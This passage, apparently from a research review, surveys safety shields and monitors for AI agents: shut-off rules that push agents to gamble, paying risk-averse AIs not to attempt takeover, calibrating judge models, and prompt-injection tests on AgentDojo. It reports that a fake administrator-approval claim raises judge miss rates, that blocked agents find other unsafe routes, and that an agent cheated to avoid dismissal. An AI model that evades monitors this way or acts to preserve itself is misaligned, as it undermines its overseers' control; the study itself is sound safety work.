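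The idea could be extended to blocks by giving the agent no preference between courses of events that contain different numbers of blocks. It would then compare the venture with the bond once assuming that nothing gets blocked and once assuming that the shield steps in. Proposing the venture is much better in the first case and, if the shield always substitutes the bond, no worse in the second. The agent would leave the shield alone but propose the venture at every opportunity, as Q-learning does.

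## Shut-off rules, risk attitudes and the urge to gamble

A shield that blocks an action usually leaves the agent running. An operator can also use a harsher rule that stops the agent once its losses reach a limit. This rule can make an agent gamble when it otherwise would not, even though it seems to protect against gambling.

### Losses that don't count

*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025), by Daniel Jarne Ornia and colleagues, explains this with a simple model. The agent has a budget *b*, which rises or falls with each reward but can't go below zero. When the budget reaches zero, the run ends and the agent earns nothing more. A loss larger than the budget therefore costs the agent only the budget, so a reward of *R* counts as

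max(−*b*, *R*).

This protection from large losses is called limited liability. In the study's main example, an AI assistant helps a person with a difficult problem. The budget is the person's accumulated satisfaction, and the person ends the conversation when it runs out. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give an extreme, very detailed one.

| Action | Possible rewards | Expected reward | Expected reward with a budget of 10 |
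|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

With a budget of 10, losses of 20 and 100 both count as 10. The moderate answer is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 to the assistant, and the extreme answer is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9. If this is the last round, the assistant gives the extreme answer, although the moderate one is better for the person on average. It would do the same with any budget below 50. With a budget of 10, its calculation would not change even if the worst possible loss were a million points.

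The same rule can create a taste for long shots. Suppose an agent's run ends once it has lost $20,000 of a client's money, and on its last day it has already lost $19,000. It can place a bet with a 1% chance of gaining $200,000 and a 99% chance of losing $50,000. The client's expected loss is $47,500. But the agent counts at most another $1,000 of losses, so by its own measure the bet is worth

0.01 × $200,000 − 0.99 × $1,000 = $1,010.

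### When the agent gambles and when it plays safe

A shut-off rule can also make an agent more cautious, because the agent misses all later rewards once it is shut off. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that the overall effect depends on the budget and how many rounds remain.

| Budget | Few rounds left | Many rounds left |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Gambles | Plays safe |
| Large | Maximises expected reward | Maximises expected reward |

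A budget is certainly large enough if it could absorb the worst possible loss in every remaining round. With a small budget, the agent has to weigh reward now against survival. Suppose that a safer action gives up ε of immediate reward, after the limit on losses, and raises the chance of surviving the round by β. If the later rounds are worth *v* to any agent that survives, it prefers the safer action when

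β · *v* > ε.

The study's theorem includes a further term for cases where the value of the later rounds depends on the budget. *v* grows with the number of rounds, so even a slightly better chance of survival becomes worth giving up some immediate reward for. In the last round *v* is zero, so only the immediate reward matters.

A coin game shows the switch. A player starts with $1 and chooses a silver or gold coin in each round. The silver coin always pays $1. The gold coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability, so its average payoff is zero if losses count in full. The game ends if the player runs out of money.

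| Rounds | Expected final balance, gold first | Expected final balance, silver first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $6.88 | $6.50 |
| 10 | $10.00 | $11.00 |

Jarne Ornia and colleagues gave this game to five language models. In the three-round game, the three reasoning models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose gold when they had time to think and silver when the prompt told them to answer quickly. The two models without built-in reasoning, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, chose silver. All five chose silver in the ten-round game.

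This suggests that better reasoning can make an agent more likely to exploit limited liability. But the researchers present the test as an illustration without statistical weight, and the models are now old. The prompt also didn't say what happens when a loss exceeds the player's balance. o3's calculation stopped the balance at zero, while GPT-4o's let it fall to −$9, so the models' answers may have differed partly because of different readings of the rules. In the ten-round game, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly, but its calculation for the final round ignored the limit on losses.

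Threats of dismissal can also lead to misconduct. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) describes an agent that worked properly under normal conditions but misbehaved when consecutive company losses would get it dismissed. The study also introduces 1,000 test situations and concludes that leading models may take risky actions under such pressure. Cheating to avoid dismissal isn't the same as accepting a bad bet, so this evidence supports the model of limited liability only indirectly.

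### Removing the incentive to gamble

A bigger penalty for the disaster doesn't deter the agent, because it already expects to lose its whole budget. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that the operator can instead reward a safe action, provided that it shares no possible outcome with the dangerous one. In the assistant example, only a request for more detail leads to the neutral outcome, so a bonus of more than 8 points for that outcome makes asking the best choice. A bonus for satisfying the person would favor the extreme answer over the moderate one, because the extreme answer satisfies the person slightly more often.

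Another remedy is to make the agent plan further ahead. In the study's calculations, the assistant stops choosing the risky answer at low budgets once it plans somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds ahead. But longer plans take more computing, and the agent still has an incentive to gamble as the end approaches. The model also assumes a perfectly rational agent that knows every probability and has only one resource to protect.

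If the operator controls the agent's score, a simpler solution is to keep counting losses after the run has ended. The extreme answer is then worth 4.5 again, whatever the budget. This is easy in training, where a program computes the score. It would not help with an agent whose goals concern only what happens before the shut-off.

### Which shields create the problem

A rule that shuts down a trading agent after a certain loss fits the model closely, because the agent is no worse off after a huge loss than after one that just reaches the limit. A shield that blocks one dangerous action and lets the run continue doesn't fit the model, because the loss never happens and the agent can still earn rewards from other actions.

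The Simplex design with a latched switch, which keeps the backup controller in charge until a person resets it, is an intermediate case. The agent loses its future rewards, as it would in a shut-off. But the switch acts before the harm occurs, so there is no loss yet for the agent to partly ignore.

An operator who wants a shut-off rule should therefore combine it with a shield that blocks any action that could overshoot the limit. With a budget of 10, the shield would block both of the assistant's answers, and the assistant could only ask for more detail. The moderate answer would require a budget above 20, and the extreme answer a budget above 100. The shield would also block the trading agent's last bet, because the bet could lose $50,000 when only $1,000 remains.

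### Agents that are averse to risk

Another way to prevent gambling is to change how the agent values money. The *Risk-Averse AIs* essay from Forethought, which Elliott Thornley wrote with the philosopher William MacAskill, applies this to resources such as money and computing power. Its ideal is constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), with the utility function

*u*(*w*) = 1 − e<sup>−α*w*</sup>.

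Here *w* is the AI's own wealth, including the present value of its future payments, and α determines how risk-averse it is. In the essay's main example, α is 0.01 per dollar, so the AI prefers a certain $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing.

"Constant" means that the AI's existing wealth doesn't affect its choices. If it already has *w* and might gain *x*, then e<sup>−α(*w* + *x*)</sup> = e<sup>−α*w*</sup> · e<sup>−α*x*</sup>, so its wealth multiplies the exponential term of every option by the same number. The AI therefore doesn't become bolder as it grows richer, and trainers can identify the correct choice without knowing how much it owns or expects to receive.

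The proposal is meant for AIs whose goals turn out to differ from their developers' goals. Developers would pay such an AI to cooperate, and it could spend the money as it liked, subject to checks. Suppose the AI has a 50% chance of seizing everything and gets nothing if it fails. If it cooperates, it has a 51% chance of receiving a promised payment *x*. Since utility never exceeds 1, the takeover attempt is worth at most 0.5, and the AI prefers to cooperate if

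0.51 · (1 − e<sup>−0.01*x*</sup>) > 0.5.

This means that e<sup>−0.01*x*</sup> must be below 0.01/0.51, or 1/51, so *x* must be above 100 · ln 51, about $393.18. A payment of $394 is therefore enough. More generally, if the AI is paid with probability *p* and a takeover succeeds with probability *q*, the payment must exceed

(1/α) · ln( *p* / (*p* − *q*) ),

and no payment is enough if *p* is not greater than *q*.

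| Chance of payment | Chance of successful takeover | Payment needed (α = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | $81 |
| 51% | 30% | $89 |
| 51% | 50% | $393 |
| 99% | 98% | $460 |
| 98% | 99% | No payment is enough |

Forethought calculates that $394 corresponds to a wage of about 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future payments by 10% a year. A promise that small is also easier for the AI to believe than an enormous one. The essay recommends paying well above the minimum, partly because nobody will know α exactly.

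A wide range of α would work. With α = 0.000001, the AI is almost indifferent to risk in gambles of about $1,000, but a payment of about $3.94 million would still be enough. If α is too high, the AI becomes overly risk-averse and prone to petty theft. It would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394.

This utility function has an upper bound but no lower bound, so it makes an AI extremely wary of large losses. With α = 0.01 and no initial wealth, losing $2,000 would lower the AI's utility by about 485 million. Even a 1 in 100 million chance of that loss lowers expected utility by 4.85, while no gain can raise it by more than 1, so the AI would refuse the gamble whatever the prize. But limited liability removes this protection. If the AI's wealth can't fall below zero, a loss can never lower its utility by more than 1, however much the loss harms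 someone else.

### From small gambles to enormous ones

Developers can't safely train an AI on real opportunities to seize power, so they have to train it on small gambles and hope it stays risk-averse when the stakes are enormous. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) introduced a benchmark called RiskAverseOOD, in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, to measure whether it does. For their main tests, they trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on gambles with prizes of at most $100. The largest test prizes represented resources far beyond the world economy. In these tests, the model chose between "cooperate", a likely but modest gain, and "rebel", a less likely but enormous one.

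| Training | Share of "cooperate" choices at the highest stakes |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Activation steering (adjusting the model's internal activity as it answers) | 39% |
| Direct preference optimisation (learning from pairs of better and worse answers) | 52% |
| Supervised fine-tuning (imitating worked answers) | about 70% |
| Tie training (the same, with some questions that have several equally good answers) | about 70% |

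The learned caution carried over at least partly across 98 orders of magnitude, and the researchers found similar effects in four other models. This is a surprisingly large effect for such simple training. But Zhang and colleagues say the method isn't yet consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe. A model that chooses to rebel 30% of the time has a 51% chance of rebelling at least once in two independent choices. The choices were also hypothetical and came with exact probabilities, which a model wouldn't have in a real opportunity to rebel.

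A model trained to judge reasoning did much better, scoring risk-averse reasoning above reasoning that was too bold or too cautious in 99.6% of comparisons. Comparing two answers is easier than producing a good one, but the result suggests such a model could be useful inside a shield even if the agent's own risk aversion is unreliable.

Forethought proposes a more ambitious method, which pays the AI real money during ordinary reinforcement learning. Each payment depends on the reward and on what the AI has already earned, so that every unit of reward adds the same amount of utility. For example, if α = 0.01 and each point of reward adds 0.25 to utility, the first two points together earn $69, and the third earns another $69. A policy that maximises expected reward then also maximises the expected utility of money. The method needs tasks with more than two possible total rewards, because with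 only two, the same policy is best under every attitude to risk.

### Training a character

Training on a benchmark's examples may teach a model to recognise the question format rather than give it a general attitude to risk. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, therefore trained models on descriptions of a risk-averse character. One statement in these descriptions begins "I am risk-averse, not timid". They also specified the CARA function with α = 0.01.

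The training used two copies of the same model, a teacher with the description in its prompt and a student without it. The student answered open-ended questions about uncertain decisions, and training moved its word choices towards those the teacher would have made. The questions covered subjects such as personal finance and charity, but none used the benchmark's format of numerical probabilities and fixed options.

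The researchers tested 12 versions of the description on two Qwen models and two Gemma models. On the original benchmark, the students were competitive with models trained directly on its format. The more revealing tests changed the format, for example by hiding the decision inside a larger task, replacing numbers with words such as "likely", or requiring the model to act through a tool.

On these tests, the best students for the two Qwen models made the risk-averse choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on the benchmark. When there was no list of options, the benchmark-trained models often put the whole budget into the gamble. But on the Gemma models, benchmark training worked as well as character training or better. The high Qwen scores also come from the best of 12 versions, and Qwen students generally absorbed the character much less fully than Gemma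 students did.

Statements about what the model is like worked better than instructions for particular situations, and adding worked examples usually made the results worse. The largest Gemma student was too cautious on every gamble close to the point where it should have been indifferent. The learned attitude carried over only weakly to decisions about lives saved or another person's money.

General ability changed little, but all four models became more inclined toward immediate rewards. Dhoot and colleagues treat this as an unintended side effect. It could matter under a shut-off rule, because an agent that cares less about later rounds has less reason to protect its budget and may start to gamble earlier.

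### Near-certain success and delayed attempts

Even a risk-averse AI would choose to take over if it were nearly certain of success. Forethought accepts this and argues that risk aversion is most useful before AIs become that powerful. An earlier AI might be less confident because it suspected that an apparent opportunity was a test or that monitors were watching. Developers could pay it to reveal unintended goals, look for security flaws or help align its successors.

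Critics of the proposal argue that a risk-averse AI might accept payments until it became powerful enough to succeed. A bolder AI might try sooner and fail, which would give developers much clearer evidence of danger than a confession made for money. An AI might also be too cautious to admit anything, even for a generous payment.

The reply is that developers who wait for a bolder AI to fail risk it succeeding, and even a failed attempt might not persuade anyone, because the AI could invent a harmless explanation. This reply seems convincing as long as risk-averse AIs accept the payments and do useful work in return. If they only wait, the proposal gives developers more time but little else.

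Another worry is that a sophisticated AI would decide that its preferences were foolish, since it would turn down a 50% chance of the universe for a 51% chance of $394. Forethought replies that these preferences are consistent. If an AI with this utility function dislikes each of several independent gambles, it also dislikes taking them all together, so expecting many similar choices gives it no reason to become bolder. This shows that the AI could keep its preferences without contradicting itself, but not that training would produce such stable preferences.

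### What shields and risk-averse agents add to each other

Risk aversion can prevent gambles that a shield would allow. A strict shield with a minimum balance lets an agent buy a $10 lottery ticket with a one-in-a-billion chance of a huge prize. A CARA agent with α = 0.01 would refuse to buy the ticket with its own money, because spending the $10 would lower its utility by about 0.1 units and the chance of winning would add at most a billionth of a unit of expected utility. It ignores a stranger's implausible promises for the same reason.

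A risk-averse agent also has less reason to evade the shield. An agent that maximises expected value would try a trick to get the all-or-nothing venture past the shield even if the trick worked only once in 100 attempts. A risk-averse agent with α = 0.000001 that owns the $1 million itself would rather keep the money than risk it on the venture, so even a successful trick would make it worse off.

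CARA applies to the agent's own wealth, so the calculation changes when the money belongs to a client. Forethought points out that employers can design an agent's pay so that it acts as if it were risk-neutral with their money, as hedge funds do with traders. An agent paid to maximise the client's expected balance would choose the venture, even if it was very cautious with its own money. The operator therefore has to design the pay around the client's attitude to risk or use a shield to protect the client's account.

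A shield can also stop some of the risky choices that training fails to prevent. If an agent chooses a dangerous gamble 30% of the time and the shield misses 5% of such gambles, a gamble gets through 1.5% of the time, provided the two failures are independent. They might not be, because a gamble described in an unfamiliar way could cause both the agent and a shield that relies on a similar language model to fail.

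Finally, a shield can reduce the payment needed to get an AI to cooperate. If the AI has a 51% chance of being paid, lowering its chance of a successful takeover from 50% to 30% reduces the payment needed from $393 to $89. For an AI that values resources without limit, a takeover attempt would still be worth 30% of the universe, so with the same 51% chance of payment, the developers would have to promise it more than half of the universe.

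## Which rules can be enforced on an open-ended agent

A shield can easily enforce some rules on an agent with open-ended tools, even without a complete model of what the agent might do. Other rules are impossible for any shield to enforce, and many of the rest depend on a judgement that will sometimes be wrong.

### Monitors that can only stop a program

The theory comes from computer security, where firewalls and operating systems have long checked programs as they run. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) asks which rules a monitor can enforce if it sees each step a program is about to take and can only allow the step or stop the program. Such a monitor can't see the future, and it doesn't know what the program would have done in other circumstances. Any rule it enforces must therefore meet three conditions:

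1. The rule judges each run of the program by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs.
2. Once a run has broken the rule, no later step can put it right. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor can't let a violation through in the hope that the program will make up for it.
3. Every violation shows up after finitely many steps.

A rule that meets these conditions is a safety property. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file.

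A monitor can't enforce a rule that requires an agent to act, because the agent can choose to do nothing. Suppose a customer has paid for a service. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else before delivering it, but it can't make the seller deliver. The same limit applies to language-model agents. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) points out that a shield that refuses bookings can prevent a wrong one but can't force the right one, so the remaining failures are omissions.

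Even some safety properties can't be enforced just by stopping the program. "No user waits more than 60 seconds for access" is a safety property, since a violation is plain once the 60 seconds have passed, but time keeps passing after a monitor stops the program. Stopping it would work if the limit were 60 program steps instead. Similarly, if an agent is moving money between two of a client's accounts, blocking its actions can't by itself ensure that the money arrives by the end of the day. Ensuring that requires something that can act, such as a backup controller.

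### Holding actions back

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies a more powerful monitor, the edit automaton, which can suppress the program's actions and insert its own. It can therefore hold back a series of actions while the program continues as if they had succeeded. If the series turns out to be acceptable, the monitor carries out all of it, and otherwise none of it. Databases handle transactions in a similar way.

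To enforce a rule, a monitor must be sound, meaning that whatever it lets through obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it leaves a run unchanged if the run already obeys the rule. Without the transparency requirement, a monitor could enforce almost any prohibition by blocking everything.

The rule that every payment must later be confirmed isn't a safety property, because a later confirmation repairs the violation that a payment creates. An edit automaton can still enforce the rule by holding each payment until the program issues the confirmation, then releasing both. Ligatti and colleagues prove that this technique works for a broad class of rules they call renewal properties. Under such a rule, an endless run is acceptable exactly when it keeps reaching points where everything so far complies with the rule.

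The technique fails if each payment needs its own confirmation and the payments overlap. Suppose the program makes payments 1 and 2, confirms 1, makes payment 3, confirms 2, and so on forever. Every payment is eventually confirmed, but another payment is always unconfirmed, so a monitor that has to preserve the order of the actions can never safely release any of them. Ligatti and colleagues give an equivalent example of a program that opens and closes several resources.

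A more serious limit for agents is that the monitor can hold back an action only if nobody outside needs to see it. It can't wait for the reply to an email before choosing whether to block the email, because no reply will come until the email is sent. Delay can also change what an action does. A share order released an hour late may go through at a very different price.

### Rules for an email and payments assistant

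*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends this theory to language-model agents whose actions can't be undone. Its running example is an assistant that can send emails and transfer money. The table shows three rules for this assistant, along with the confirmation rule.

| Rule | What the shield needs to know | Can a shield enforce it exactly? |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers to any one recipient stay within a daily cap | The total sent to each recipient that day | Yes |
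| The assistant sends nothing after the user revokes access | Whether the user has revoked access | Yes |
| No personal information goes to unapproved recipients | Whether an email contains personal information | Only if it recognises personal information without error |
| Every payment is later confirmed | What the assistant will do in future | No |

Ray proves that a shield of this kind can enforce a rule exactly if and only if the rule is a safety property and the shield's memory and the available facts are enough to determine whether the actions so far comply. The shield then blocks any action that would break the rule. For example, if the cap is $1,000 and the agent has already sent $700, the shield allows a transfer of $300 and blocks one of $400.

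The shield can't enforce the confirmation rule because it has to allow or block the payment before it knows whether a confirmation will follow. If it allows the payment, the assistant may never confirm it, and the money will already be gone. If it blocks the payment, it may interfere with an assistant that was about to comply. Substituting another action doesn't help, since a different action would also change a compliant run and an equivalent payment would raise the same problem. The operator can avoid this by requiring a confirmation before each payment instead, which is a safety property.

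Operators also need to know whether their rules make sense together. Ray shows that if a rule language has two counters that can go up and down, no program can always tell whether a set of rules would ever block anything. For spending caps, quotas and revoked access, a program can always tell.

### Misses and false blocks

The rule about personal information requires a judge, usually a language model that gives each proposed action a risk score. The judge will rate some harmless actions as risky and some violations as safe, and the shield can reduce one kind of mistake only by accepting more of the other. In an example with invented numbers, a judge gives each email one of three scores.

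| Score | Share of violating emails | Share of compliant emails |
|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 5% |
| Medium | 15% | 25% |
| Low | 5% | 70% |

If the shield blocks only emails with high scores, it misses 20% of violations and falsely blocks 5% of compliant emails. If it also blocks medium scores, it misses 5% and falsely blocks 30%. If it blocks medium scores only two-thirds of the time, it misses 10% and falsely blocks about 22%. To catch every violation, it would have to block low scores too, and therefore every email.

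As Ray emphasises, no rule or extra layer of software can beat this trade-off using only this judge's scores. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem in statistics, proves that the best strategy is to block first where violations are most common relative to compliant actions, which here means high scores, then medium, then low.

More information can improve a judge's scoring of tool calls, but only if the judge can use it. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of identical tool calls. In each pair, the instruction for one call came from the user and the instruction for the other came from a tool's output, such as a web page, which has no authority to give orders. A judge that sees only the call can do no better than chance. When the judges also saw where the instruction came from, a model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised call the higher score in 116 pairs. A model with 3 billion did so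 in only 15 pairs and scored the rest equally, and one with half a billion did not distinguish the calls in any pair.

### Small miss rates over long tasks

A low miss rate may not be enough for a long task, because misses add up, as small risks of harm do. If misses are independent, a shield with a 1% miss rate has a 63% chance of missing at least one of 100 violating steps. If each of the 100 steps has only a 10% chance of being a violation, the chance of at least one miss falls to 9.5%. To keep the risk below 5% for an agent that breaks the rule at all 100 steps, the shield needs a miss rate of about 1 in 2,000.

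### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Conformal calibration is a way to set the judge's threshold so that the miss rate stays below a chosen target τ. It needs a sample of known violations but no assumption about how the scores are distributed:

1. Have the judge score *n* known violations.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Calculate *k*, which is (*n* + 1) · τ rounded down to a whole number.
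4. Set the threshold at the *k*-th lowest score, and block every action that scores at least that much.

Suppose there are 19 known violations and the target miss rate is 10%, so *k* is 2. If a new violation comes from the same source as the 19, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. It falls below the second-lowest known score in at most two of these places, so the chance of a miss is at most 10%. This is an average over possible samples, so a shield calibrated on an unlucky sample may miss more.

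When (*n* + 1) · τ is less than 1, *k* is zero and the method provides no threshold, so the shield can keep its guarantee only by blocking everything. With a 5% target, this happens when there are fewer than 19 known violations. Long tasks require many more, because the simplest method divides the target by the number of steps. A 5% target for a 100-step task becomes 0.05% per step, which requires at least 1,999 known violations. Calibrating on whole tasks avoids the division, so 19 tasks could be enough, but they must resemble future tasks from start to finish.

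The guarantee covers only misses. A shield that blocks everything satisfies it perfectly.

### Twenty-three judges

Ray tried this with 23 language-model judges on text from AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether agents follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. The judges scored 97 ordinary user requests and 35 attacker goals. Depending on the judge, a randomly chosen attacker goal outscored a randomly chosen user request 66% to 86% of the time, with ties counted as half. Larger models were not consistently better.

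Each calibration used half of the data and so included only about 17 attacks. With a target of 5%, every judge's shield had to block everything. With a target of 10%, a shield based on the model Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of attacks but falsely blocked 78% of ordinary requests. With so few attacks, the 10% target sets the threshold at the lowest score of any attack in the sample, so a single harmless-looking attack can lower it.

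The judges might have done better with more context, since they saw only the text of each instruction. They did better on a separate set of 60 tool calls that included clear violations. With a target of 10% on that set, a judge with 7 billion parameters blocked only 3% of compliant calls, while one with 3 billion blocked 58% and one with half a billion blocked everything. The share of compliant calls blocked to meet a guarantee therefore depends heavily on how well the judge separates violations from ordinary work.

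When Ray added a short claim of administrator approval to the attacks, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the 11 judges.

### How blocking changes what the agent does next

These tests scored fixed lists of text. Ray also ran a small language-model agent through 949 AgentDojo episodes with hidden attacks, first without a shield and then with two different shields.

| Shield | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
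|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| Judge with 7 billion parameters, high threshold | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| Judge with 3 billion parameters, lower threshold | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The stricter shield stopped most attacks, but mainly by blocking 78% of all the agent's calls, a figure that matches the earlier false-block rate only by coincidence. In the 560 office-work episodes, no attack succeeded even without a shield, yet the stricter shield still reduced the share of completed tasks from 26.4% to 16.3%. The lighter shield interfered little with the agent's work, but its effect on attacks was too small to distinguish from chance.

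Ray then repeated 389 episodes to compare individual outcomes. With the stricter shield, 34 attacks that had succeeded without it failed, but five others succeeded only when the shield was present. For the lighter shield, the figures were 29 and 22. Ray attributes the new successes to blocks that send the agent down a different path, where it may fall for an attack it would otherwise have avoided. But some of these differences may be random variation between runs, which the tests reduced but didn't eliminate. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) also reports that agents find other unsafe routes after a shield blocks the direct one.

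Records of an agent working without a shield can't settle how well a shield will perform, because they don't show how the agent responds to being blocked. Two assistants might behave identically when nothing stops them, but after a blocked payment, one gives up and the other proposes a new payment, which may also break the rules. The shield has to intervene once for the first assistant and perhaps repeatedly for the second, with more chances to make a mistake. Both assistants have the same records from before the shield was added, so the operator can't use those records to tell them apart. Ray proves this in general, so operators have to test with the shield switched on.

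A shield that keeps a record of its own blocks can also make better decisions. In a small model Ray invented, 40% of first proposals get a high score, and 80% of those are violations. The other 60% get a low score, and 20% of those are violations. The task ends if the shield allows the first proposal. Otherwise, the agent makes a second proposal, which always gets a low score but is a violation 60% of the time if the first score was high and 2% of the time if it was low. The table shows how many compliant proposals the best shield of each type blocks per task if the chance of a violation may not exceed 5%.

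| What the shield uses | Compliant proposals blocked per task |
|---|---|
| Its full memory of the task | 0.55 |
| The current score and the step number | 0.86 |
| The same score threshold at every step | 1.14 |

### Judging a whole plan

A rule against reckless gambles is much harder to enforce than a spending cap. It fails the first of Schneider's conditions because the record of a single run doesn't show the plan's odds of success.

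A shield can work around this by using a judge to rate actions. "The agent never takes an action that the judge rates as reckless" is a safety property, so a shield can enforce it exactly. But the difficulty remains, because the judge has to estimate the stakes and the odds.

The judge also needs to evaluate sequences of actions, because recklessness is seldom visible in one action. An agent might open a trading account, apply for a loan, transfer the money and place an order. These ordinary steps amount to a gamble only in combination. A judge that checks single actions may not flag a problem until the final order, when the client already owes the money. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a similar gap between the safety of single actions, which most existing systems check, and the safety of the whole task.

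The operator could require the agent to submit its plan in advance. The judge would assess the whole plan, and the shield would enforce it by blocking any other action. This suits routine tasks, but an agent doing open-ended research can't list its actions before it knows what it will find. The agent might also describe a gamble as something safer.

A cruder solution is to replace the judgement with a stricter rule about single actions, such as a ban on borrowing and a limit of $50,000 on any one investment. Schneider points out that enforcing a stricter rule also enforces the original one but may block harmless behaviour. The investment limit would need to apply to the total of connected investments, or the agent could split the same gamble among 20 recipients.

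Calibration provides less assurance against long shots than against ordinary violations. Reckless plans are rare, so examples are hard to collect. The guarantee also covers only how often the shield misses, not how much harm each miss does, so a shield can meet a 1% target and still miss the one plan that ruins the client. An agent that keeps revising a plan until it passes also produces violations unlike those in the sample. If it rewords the same gamble 100 times and each version has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is again 63%.

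### Do language-model agents break the shield's assumptions?

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single check can make a language-model agent safe. Its example is a care robot that has to visit three residents, bring them water if they need it and leave them alone during rest periods. Before the robot sets off, its operator can check whether its plan fits these instructions. Checking whether a room is open to the robot requires sensor readings taken on the way, and checking whether its arm is moving safely is possible only during the movement.

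Bensalem and colleagues therefore propose a separate layer for each of these checks, with its own probability of working. If each layer works 99% of the time, all three work together at least 0.99 + 0.99 + 0.99 − 2 = 97% of the time, even if their failures are connected. Their claim in the appendix is weaker than the one in the title. They accept that one component could carry out all three checks in turn, and object mainly that this would make each check harder to certify. They also acknowledge that their guarantees don't ensure usefulness, since a layer could meet the guarantees by blocking every action.

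They criticize shields from reinforcement learning for requiring known safety dynamics in the form of an MDP, an assumption that language-model settings "structurally violate". They argue this only briefly, but it is plausible because nobody can write out an MDP for the open web. Bensalem and colleagues add that each step an agent takes depends on the earlier ones, so statistical methods that assume independent samples don't apply directly.

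One reply is that a strict shield's guarantee holds for any agent, even an unpredictable one such as a language model that responds differently to the same instruction. The shield needs a model only of the environment, and some rules require hardly any model. To enforce a spending cap, for example, the shield can add up the agent's own transfers without predicting anything.

There is also evidence that simple checks can work without an MDP. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, gave an airline-booking agent a shield with four fixed rules, which compared each proposed change with the current booking records. The agent completed 42.0% of tasks correctly, up from 29.6%, partly because it received a reason for each refusal and could try something else. Almost all the improvement came from one rule, which was right all 161 times it blocked something. Another was right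 only 5% of the time, so even simple rules need testing.

The criticism is much stronger when a rule depends on probabilities. A shield can enforce a $1,000 cap on transfers without knowing how the recipients will behave, but it can't enforce a 1% limit on the chance of ruin without some estimate of what will happen to the money.

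## Guardrails for language-model agents and their measured results

Most shields for language-model agents, usually called guardrails, compare the agent's actions with rules rather than estimate the financial outcome. They differ mainly in where the rules come from and what the agent receives after the guardrail blocks an action.

### Rules written by hand

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a small language in which each rule names an event, a condition and a response. Before any bank transfer, one rule checks whether the recipient is a verified family member and, if not, makes the agent ask the user to confirm. The agent can send $100 to the user's son Bob without asking, but not to a new employee who is also called Bob.

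A rule can stop the task, ask the user, run an action chosen in advance, or tell the model about the violation so that it plans again. Its conditions can refer to the user's request, everything the agent has done so far, and the next action.

One test used SafeAgentBench, a set of simulated household tasks. Without rules, the agent carried out up to 79% of the hazardous tasks, depending on the type of hazard. With rules, it carried out none, and its success rate on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. Each rule check took one to three milliseconds, in a run of about ten seconds.

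Wang and colleagues wrote the rules by hand for the kinds of hazard in the benchmark, which makes the perfect record less impressive. Twelve rules covered 250 hazardous tasks, and one rule about pouring liquids covered 96 of them. That rule allows pouring only onto listed objects, such as houseplants, so it would also block pouring water onto a harmless unlisted object.

In a second test, a coding agent received 750 risky requests. It wrote a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 (79%) of these programs. The reported detection rate of over 90% is consistent with these counts if it excludes two categories in which the agent never wrote the flaw described in the request. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 (17%) harmless. Because all the requests were risky, the test doesn't measure how often the rules would interrupt ordinary programming.

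Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 language model write the rules. In the household tasks, about 96% of the actions these rules blocked were unsafe, but the rules blocked only 71% of unsafe actions. One rule banned all pouring, which would stop the agent from watering a plant.

### Rules taken from policy documents

Many companies have written policies that can run to hundreds of pages. *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses GPT-4o to extract individual policies from such documents and translate them into temporal logic. The model then splits vague rules into ones that a program can check, merges duplicates and groups the rules by the type of action they cover.

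When an agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent retrieves the rules for that type of action. It then uses language models and other tools to establish the relevant facts, such as whether the user has given consent. Each rule has a weight, learned from examples of safe and unsafe actions. The system compares two versions of the situation, one in which the agent acts and one in which it doesn't. The probability of each version is proportional to e<sup>*W*</sup>, where *W* is the total weight of the rules it satisfies. The action may go ahead if

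*P*(act) − *P*(don't act) ≥ ε,

where the operator chooses ε. Suppose ε is −0.1 and the action breaks one rule with a weight of 2. If everything else is equal, *P*(act) is 1/(1 + e<sup>2</sup>), or about 0.12, and *P*(don't act) is 0.88. The difference is −0.76, so ShieldAgent rejects the action. If the rule's weight were only 0.1, the difference would be −0.05, and the action would go ahead despite breaking the rule.

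These figures measure how strongly the rules count against an action, not the probability that it will cause harm. A policy that never mentions speculative investments would therefore give the same result for a bond and an all-or-nothing venture.

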